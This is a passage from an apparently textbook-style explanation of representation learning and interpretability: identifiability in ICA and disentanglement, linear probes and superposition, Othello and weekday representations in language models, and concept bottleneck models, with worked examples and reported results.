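If accuracy can't select the coordinates, perhaps a statistical property of the data can, such as independence, which means that the value of one feature gives no information about the others. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering hidden sources $s$ from observed data $x$, under the assumption that the sources are independent and produce the data.

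This works when the mixing is linear, $x = As$ with an invertible matrix $A$, and the sources aren't Gaussian (bell-shaped). *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives the intuition. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the weighted sums of $x$ that look least Gaussian are the sources. ICA recovers them except for their order, sign and scale. If the sources are all Gaussian with equal spread, the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so ICA can't recover the sources.

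With non-linear mixing, $x = f(s)$, the problem returns for every distribution. Georges Darmois gave the key construction in the early 1950s. Take people's height $x_1$ and weight $x_2$, and replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Suppose we encode each person by their height and the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so height and percentile are independent, and together they determine the weight. The same construction works if we start from weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or if we start from the sum of height and weight. Each choice gives an encoding that loses no information and has independent features, but the features measure different things in each encoding. *Nonlinear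 ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any observed variable could count as an independent component.

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed how to construct families of solutions to the nonlinear ICA problem, and that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one restricts the mixing functions. For two dimensions, they proved that a strong restriction, that the mixing preserves angles, makes the solution unique only up to a rotation, given some other assumptions.

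### The impossibility theorem

Much of the later work on this problem aims for disentangled representations. Suppose a few factors, such as an object's position and size, generate each image. In a disentangled representation, a change in one factor changes only one coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabeled data alone.

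Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be at least two independent factors with a probability density $p(z) = p(z_1)\cdots p(z_d)$. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, from the possible values of $z$ to themselves, such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \;\text{ for all } u.$$

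The condition on the derivatives means every original factor affects every new one, so the two sets are completely entangled. The condition on the probabilities means the new factors have the same distribution as the original ones.

The proof turns any such distribution into a round cloud, where a rotation leaves no trace:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, using a function $g$. The results are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.
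2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard bell curve, using a function $h$. The data now form a round cloud.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection $A$ that has no zero entries. This mixes all the coordinates but leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged.
4. Undo $h$ and then $g$, which restores the original distribution.

The complete function is $f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g$, and each of the infinitely many choices of $A$ gives a different $f$.

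For example, let an object's position and size be independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and let $A$ be a rotation by 45 degrees. An object with position 0.84 and size 0.50 corresponds to (1, 0) in the round cloud. The rotation moves it to (0.71, 0.71), which converts back to (0.76, 0.76). If only the size grows to 0.84, both new factors change, giving (0.50, 0.92).

Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to position and size. A different process could have generated exactly the same images from the new factors, and the representation is entangled with respect to those factors. The method uses only the images, so it has no way to distinguish the two processes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with infinitely many images.

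However, the theorem covers arbitrary data, and real images may have a structure that makes the natural factors easier for a network to learn than the mixed ones. A method therefore needs assumptions that suit the data, but the theorem does not mean that every attempt must fail.

To test existing methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Each variant has a penalty that pushes those numbers toward independence. The researchers ran each variant with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. They knew the true factors behind every image, so they could score the results with six measures of disentanglement.

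The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Nobody could have identified the lucky runs from unlabeled data, because no quantity computed from such data, such as the reconstruction error, tracked the scores consistently.

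Good settings didn't transfer well either. Locatello and colleagues chose the best setting for one dataset and measure, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when only the random seed changed, 59.3% when the dataset changed, and 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the dataset and the measure changed. The researchers fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. Most of the images were also synthetic, but synthetic images with a few independent factors should be an easy case.

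### Information that fixes the coordinates

Unlabeled images aren't always all there is. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that an additional observed variable $u$, such as a class label or the time of a recording, can make the factors recoverable. Their method, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), assumes that the factors are independent once $u$ is known:

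$$p(z \mid u) = p(z_1 \mid u)\cdots p(z_n \mid u).$$

Two bird factors show why this helps. Suppose that in spring both vary equally, so the data form a round cloud, and that in autumn the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, so the cloud is an ellipse stretched along the first factor's axis. Rotating by 45 degrees tilts the ellipse and gives the new coordinates a covariance of 1.5, so they are no longer independent in autumn, which violates the assumption. But if only the averages differ between the seasons, both clouds stay round after the rotation, and the two versions fit the data equally well. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains in this case.

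The guarantee has other conditions. Different factor values must always produce different images, apart from noise, and the factors' distributions must belong to a broad but specified family. The extra variable $u$ must also change these distributions in enough different ways. If ten factors can each vary in average and spread, $u$ needs at least 21 different values. *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that the proof also requires training with infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, and an optimizer that finds the best possible solution. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the result covers discrete data, such as words, after finding an error in the proof.

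On artificial data with five sources and 40 time segments, where $u$ was the segment's index, iVAE's features had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources.

Even in a perfect result, the factors are recovered in an unknown order, and each may be stretched or compressed along its scale, so someone still has to work out what each one measures. The factors also may not be the concepts people use. Beak length and wing length are useful concepts for a birdwatcher, but they aren't independent even within one species, because both are longer in larger birds.

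Interventions can also supply the missing information, and Locatello and colleagues recommend methods that learn by interacting with their surroundings. In the rotated bird example, lengthening only the beak changes one of the original coordinates, $z_2$, but both of the rotated ones, $r_1$ and $r_2$. This requires altering one factor while keeping everything else the same, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a collection of photographs.

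The most direct remedy is to have people state which concepts they want. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) does this with pairs of images that share a concept, such as two smiling faces or two faces that aren't smiling. It uses these pairs to train an invertible network that converts a latent representation into groups of coordinates, one group per concept. The method first has to add back the information that the classifier discarded, which it takes from a separate autoencoder. It doesn't change the original classifier, so accuracy stays the same. The method requires someone to choose the concepts and supply pairs for each.

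### Comparing pictures instead of reading coordinates

A rotation changes every coordinate but leaves the distances between points the same. An explanation that relies only on distances therefore avoids the rotation problem. The prototypical part network (ProtoPNet) takes this approach. It classifies a bird by comparing patches of its picture with prototypes, each of which is the latent representation $p$ of a patch from a training picture. A patch with representation $z$ gets the similarity score

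$$\log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, so the score is highest when the two points coincide. For each prototype, the network keeps the score of the best-matching patch, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the species. The user sees the matching patches side by side, for example two heads with the same markings.

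This explanation makes sense only if patches that are close together in the latent space also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this on pictures of 200 bird species in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They searched for pixel changes too small for people to notice, at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. In one example, a head prototype scored higher on the bird's stomach than it originally had on the head, although the network still named the right species.

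For each of 200 pictures, the researchers tried to move the match of any of the five most similar prototypes to another location. They succeeded for 99.5% of the pictures with one network and 93.0% with another. Training on deliberately perturbed pictures reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

Such perturbations don't occur by chance, so this test mainly shows that latent distance doesn't always match visible resemblance. Hoffmann and colleagues' other test is closer to ordinary practice. They applied strong JPEG compression to the training pictures of half the species, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. They tested the networks on pictures with the same compression and on the originals, then repeated the training with compression applied at random to pictures of all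 species. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network inside ProtoPNet | Half the species compressed: same compression in test | Half the species compressed: original test pictures | Random compression: half the species compressed in test | Random compression: original test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

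The networks had learned to use traces of the compression to tell species apart, but their explanations still showed plausible pairs of matching bird parts. When the researchers removed the compression from a test picture, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the picture looked almost the same to a person. Randomly compressing pictures during training mostly solved the problem, and accuracy on the original pictures came close to that of networks trained without compression. But someone has to notice the compression before they can use this remedy, and the matching bird parts did not reveal it.

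## Reading concepts from a deep representation with linear probes

Rotating a representation hides a concept from anyone who reads the coordinates one at a time, but the concept can still be recovered. In the rotated bird example, redness is still a weighted sum of the two coordinates, $z_1 = (r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt2$, so anyone who knows the weights can compute it exactly.

A linear probe is a weighted sum trained to find such weights. A researcher takes pictures with labels for one concept, such as "has a red wing", runs them through the trained network and records the latent representation $h$ at some layer. The researcher then fits a linear model that predicts the label from $h$,

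$$s = b + w^\top h,$$

and tests it on new pictures. The network itself doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy. If probes worked for every concept a user cares about, their scores would be a readable encoding of an already accurate network.

### Concepts as directions

Probes should work well if the linear representation hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, a latent representation is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

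$$h(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_m(x)\,a_m.$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present in the input $x$. In the rotated bird representation, redness has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and beak length has the direction (−0.71, 0.71).

In the strong version of the hypothesis, networks represent all their features linearly, and in the weak version they represent some of them linearly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a single counterexample refutes the strong version, while the weak version is compatible with any number of them. They recommend testing the claim one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and set of inputs.

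The results depend on the relation and the test. Researchers noticed early on that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". But GloVe, one set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues also describe work on two language models in which the step from a country to its capital was linear but the step from a company to its chief executive wasn't, although the models had learned both. Relations tended to be linear when their two members often appeared together in the training text.

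### Three features in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that people see as unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, in which a representation stores more features than it has dimensions. This can work if only a few features are active at once.

Take three features and two neurons, with directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad a_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

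Both neurons are polysemantic. The first goes up with feature 1 and down with feature 2 or 3, and the second goes up with feature 2 and down with feature 3. Suppose we probe for each feature using its own direction as the probe's weights.

| Active features | Representation $h$ | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

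The correct values would be (1, 0, 0) for the first row and (1, 1, 0) for the second. A threshold at zero identifies the active features in both rows, but it fails in the third, where three active features give the same readings as none. No choice of weights makes all the readings exact, because three weighted sums of the same two numbers always satisfy some fixed equation (here, they add up to zero), while the features can vary freely.

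A non-linear method can do better. Suppose we know that features are never negative and at most two are active. The point (½, 0.87) lies between the directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, so those two features must be active, and only a strength of 1 for each gives this point. But finding which two directions a point lies between takes more than a weighted sum.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. The rotated bird representation has two coordinates for its two features, but both coordinates mix redness with beak length. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when there are enough neurons for every feature. They therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whether features are merely mixed or in superposition matters for probes, because a linear probe can recover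 two mixed features exactly from two dimensions but can't do so for three.

### How many features linear probes can read

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that $h$ is a sum of feature directions, as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that we can recover each feature as a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. The three-feature example satisfies the first claim exactly but the second only roughly.

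If the probe for feature $i$ has weights $b_i$, its reading is

$$\hat z_i = b_i^\top h = z_i\,(b_i^\top a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i^\top a_j).$$

The first term should be close to $z_i$. The rest is interference, the amount other active features add to or subtract from the reading. In the example, each active feature subtracts ½ from each of the other two readings.

A probe's weights can differ from its feature's direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). These overlap, but a cat probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Each probe needs to have little overlap with the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues show that a probe can be almost at right angles to its feature's direction if the vectors are long enough. So a probe's weights don't necessarily show which way to move $h$ to add the concept.

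Suppose there are $m$ features, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ are active at once. The number of dimensions $d$ a network needs to keep every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, whichever features are active, depends on the decoding method. With non-linear decoding, order $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, by a classical result. Among the strengths that would produce $h$, the decoder picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that order $k^2\log m$ is enough.

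The table gives the values of these expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out all constants.

| Decoding | Order of $d$ | 50 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | $k\log(m/k)$ | 500 | 920 |
| Linear, necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | 6,300 | 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | $k^2\log m$ | 34,500 | 138,000 |

In all three cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if $k$, the number of features active at once, stays the same. As $k$ increases, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$ for non-linear decoding and to $k^2$ for linear decoding.

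These figures don't predict how wide a real network has to be, because the constants can be large. With 50 active features and an allowed error of 0.5, the explicit formula in Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 550,000 dimensions instead of 34,500.

The proof that order $k^2\log m$ is enough uses random directions. Each coordinate of each direction is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random, and each feature's probe has the same weights as its direction. A direction's overlap with itself is exactly 1. Two different directions agree on about half their coordinates, so their overlap is usually small. The chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs, so with $d$ of order $(\log m)/\mu^2$, some choice of directions keeps every overlap below $\mu$. At most $k$ features interfere with a reading, so the total interference is below $k\mu$. Setting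 $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives $d$ of order $(k^2\log m)/\varepsilon^2$.

The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes. Garg and colleagues arrange all the overlaps $b_i^\top a_j$ in a table with $m$ rows and $m$ columns, then show that too small a $d$ leads to a contradiction:

1. The table comes from vectors with $d$ coordinates, so its rank (the number of rows that aren't combinations of others) is at most $d$. Accurate readings require diagonal entries near 1. A theorem by Noga Alon says that such a table must have high rank if all its other entries are small. So if $d$ is too small, every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features includes a pair with interference above $\varepsilon/k$.
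2. Draw a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Since every group of that size contains a line, Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that there are many lines.
3. There are so many that at least one probe gets interference above $\varepsilon/k$ from $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction.
4. If those $k$ features are active together, their total interference is more than $\varepsilon$, so the reading is wrong by more than the allowed error.

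For a million features with 50 active, this version of the theorem applies only when the allowed error is above 0.79, which is too large to be useful. But Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, where a threshold on the probe's score must separate the two cases. That version holds when $k$ is below $\sqrt m$, which is 1,000 here. Applying a ReLU to the score doesn't avoid the bound, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two scores.

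All these bounds are for the worst combination of active features. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical overlap of 1/64. Fifty such overlaps add up to 0.78 if they all have the same sign, but to only about 0.11 if the signs are random. A probe can therefore be accurate on most inputs but badly wrong on the few where most of the overlaps have the same sign.

### Black and white, mine and yours

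Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 tiles. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games to predict legal moves. Its input was only lists of moves such as "A4", with no picture of the board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

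Li and colleagues then used probes to test whether the model's latent representations encode the board. The probes classified each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

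*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but changed the labels. Its linear probes classified a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the worst and best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% and 75.0% |
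| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% and 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% and 99.6% |

A probe could reach even the 75% without detecting the color of any disc. On average, about half the tiles are empty during a game, so a probe that recognized empty tiles and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 75% of the time.

The linear probe for color fails for the same reason as the linear rule for the lamp with two switches. If a black disc is +1 and a white one −1, "mine" is +1 and "yours" −1, and Black to move is +1 and White to move −1, then a disc's color is the product of its owner and the player to move. A weighted sum can't compute this product, even if the representation has a direction for each factor. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tests the same relabeling and reports linear probe accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5%, depending on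 the layer.

When a linear probe fails, the network may still have a linear representation of a closely related concept. "Mine" and "yours" are easy to understand, but the first researchers to study the model didn't think of them. Nanda and colleagues give another example, a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. It represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the natural quantity for computing gravity.

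### Circles, spirals and layers

The days of the week cannot be reduced to a single direction by relabeling them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months arranged in order around circles.

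Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and a probe measures position along the line from the center to Monday. It gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday, but distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday requires a second probe at right angles to the first. The representation is linear in the sense that the circle lies in a plane, but a user has to read the two scores together.

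A circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "notably dusty", shifted it by similar amounts. When the researchers moved the representation around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

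Context is another problem for probes. In ordinary web text, representations of the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighboring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. A probe with a fixed threshold doesn't correct for the shift unless other dimensions provide the correction.

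Numbers can form a spiral. Lee and colleagues list three language models that represent numbers this way in two-digit addition. A simplified spiral places the number $n$ at

$$\big(c\,n,\; \cos(2\pi n/10),\; \sin(2\pi n/10)\big),$$

where $c$ is small. The first coordinate gives the size of the number, and the other two give its last digit. A linear probe for $n$ finds the first coordinate, but a little noise there is enough to confuse 37 with 38. On the circle, these numbers are 36 degrees apart, but 37 and 47 coincide. Reading the exact number therefore requires both parts, and combining them isn't a weighted sum.

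A network can also store different items at different magnitudes. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*). The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence but a different magnitude for each, which the researchers compare to the layers of an onion.

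Decimal digits work in a similar way. The number 7.3 can store a 7 and a 3, but multiplying it by a fixed weight doesn't give the second digit, because the result depends mainly on the first. A reader has to identify the 7 and subtract it before reading the 3.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual symbols in a stored sequence. They first swapped the part of the representation that lay in the linear subspace assigned to each position, then tried adding the difference between two symbols, scaled for that position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

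| Size of representation | Linear subspaces | Scales |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The small networks are a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, at least for networks of this type. But the larger networks had a separate subspace for each position, so the small ones may store information in layers mainly because they lack space. The experiment doesn't show how often large language models do the same.

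### Testing whether the network uses a concept

A successful probe shows that a representation contains information about a concept, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a bird classifier's representation includes the brightness of the background, and the label predictor gives it a weight of zero. A probe could read the brightness perfectly, but changing that value in the representation would never change the predicted species. GPT-2 also represents the weekdays in a circle, but it correctly answers only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is".

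Some of the information a probe finds may not come from training. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong 27% to 29% of the time on an Othello model with random weights, compared with 20% to 23% on the model trained on random games. Random weights preserve some information about the moves, so a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy on a model with random weights.

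To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the concept's representation and see whether the output changes as expected. (In a concept bottleneck, an intervention corrects a concept's value, but here it changes a latent representation.) For the Othello model, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's direction to the representation at every layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,w_{\text{mine}},$$

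to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 2.72 without the change and 0.10 with it. This is good evidence that the model uses "mine" and "yours" to choose its moves.

Engels and colleagues did a similar test with the weekday circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that word's representation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire representation from a question about the other day. The models therefore use the starting day's position on the circle to calculate the answer.

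It would be natural to conclude that these models add days by rotating around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, show that Llama-3.1-8B does something else. They searched for a small subspace that holds a given quantity, such as the starting month, and copied only that part from one question to another:

$$h' = h + RR^\top(h_{\text{other}} - h),$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. If $R$ holds the starting month, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the key step in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time.

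After that step, Feucht and colleagues could copy the result of "6+8=" into any question about months, and the model would often answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14 or sometimes 114. It gave the expected sum, with or without extra hundreds, in over 60% of cases. The model apparently adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February. At the position where it does this, probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

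This doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues' experiment, which changed the starting day earlier in the calculation. A model can use a circle to represent the day and a different representation to do the addition. An explanation based only on the circle would be right about how the model represents the starting day but wrong about how it adds.

Interventions can also show that a plausible interpretation of a probe is wrong. Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday's representation up to halfway toward its neighbor on the circle, then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. They also compared early and late times to find a direction outside the circle's plane. A change of the same size in that direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Clock times do cause small shifts around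 the circle, but the model doesn't seem to use them to predict the hour.

Even a successful intervention may reveal only part of what a network does. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a direction that makes a language model refuse requests doesn't show that the model represents refusal only there. The Othello model is another example. In the second half of a game, it often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Changing its representation of the board still changed its moves, so it probably uses both this representation and some other method that the probes for "mine" and "yours" don't detect.

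## Concept bottlenecks and the cost of an incomplete set of concepts

A linear probe can read a concept only if the network happens to have computed it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks to compute the concepts. On pictures of birds, these networks got 3.1% to 3.4% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on an ordinary classifier. The networks then predicted the species from the concept scores alone.

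### Training a concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the encoder $g$ outputs $k$ concept scores, and the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary deep network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to $k$ neurons, one per concept. Each training example needs a label $y$ and the true values of the concepts, $c_1, \dots, c_k$, but the trained model needs only the input $x$. The loss $L_Y$ measures how far the prediction is from the label, and $L_C$ measures how far each score is from the true value of its concept.

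Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts from the input and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts, so $f$ receives the scores from $g$ only at test time. In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way, but $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

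$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c^{(i)}_j\big) \Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the concepts get. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose neurons have no assigned meaning.

The bird pictures come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), now the standard benchmark for CBMs. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape. One crowdworker without bird expertise labeled each picture, and one worker might call a belly red where another calls it reddish-brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures are labeled "black wings", every crow picture gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least 10 species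 have. Most later studies use this version.

The other task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale. Radiologists labeled each X-ray for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

| Model | Knee X-rays: root mean squared error | Birds: species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
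| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential CBM matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. Radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, so the concepts leave out little that matters for predicting it.

Koh and colleagues also analyze a simplified case that shows how a bottleneck can help. The concepts are noisy weighted sums of $d$ inputs, and the label is a noisy weighted sum of the $k$ concepts. With many training examples, the independent CBM's excess error (the part that more data would remove), divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

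$$\frac{v_C + v_Y\,k/d}{v_C + v_Y},$$

where $v_C$ measures how noisy the concepts are and $v_Y$ how noisy the label is, both as variances. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise variance in the concepts as in the label, the ratio is at most 0.1. But this assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts.

On the bird data, the independent and sequential CBMs had error rates 6.5 and 6.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary network. Joint training reduced the difference to 2.4 points, but it lets the concept scores shift in any way that helps identify the species, so the scores can encode information beyond the concepts they are supposed to represent.

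The ranking also depends on the test pictures. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the species wrong, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint CBMs. In training, the background predicted concepts less reliably than species, because many species share a concept such as black wings, which therefore appeared against many backgrounds.

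### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is really an artifact can replace the model's score for that concept with the correct value, and $f$ then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by substituting the true values from the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

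Correcting all ten concepts helped the independent CBM most, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. In the other CBMs, the label predictor had learned from the encoder's scores, which have a different distribution. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training ($\lambda = 0.01$), corrections slightly increased the error.

Interventions are less direct on the bird data because the label predictors of the sequential and joint CBMs take unbounded scores, so no single value means "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Passing probabilities to the label predictor instead made the joint CBM respond better to corrections, but raised its species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

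The simulated expert also never made a mistake, and it took the correct values from the species-level labels. If a bird looked different from most of its species, the "correction" described the species rather than the bird. This made the species easier to identify than it would be for a person looking at the picture. Koh and colleagues therefore call these results optimistic.

### The most that a set of concepts allows

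Suppose a label predictor receives the true concept values and nothing else. It has to give the same answer for every input with the same combination of values $c$. The best answer is the most common label among those inputs, which is right with probability $\max_y P(y \mid c)$. The best possible accuracy is the average of this probability over all combinations:

$$A^*(C) = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y \mid C)\big].$$

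Take eight equally common species and two concepts, with each concept's value fixed by the species.

| Red wing | Long beak | Species | Best answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A, B | A | ½ |
| Yes | No | C, D | C | ½ |
| No | Yes | E, F | E | ½ |
| No | No | G, H | G | ½ |

The maximum accuracy is 50%, even with a larger network or more training data, because the predictor can output only one species for each combination of concepts. It would still be 50% if five species shared one combination and the other three had one each. In general, $m$ different combinations among $L$ equally common species allow a maximum accuracy of $m/L$. A third concept that separates A from B, C from D and so on would raise the maximum to 100%, but one that only restates "red wing" would leave it at 50%.

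Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* that distinguishing $l$ classes takes at least $\log_2 l$ yes-or-no concepts, so the 200 bird species need at least eight. Concepts that people can name rarely divide species that efficiently, so the concept sets used in practice are much larger.

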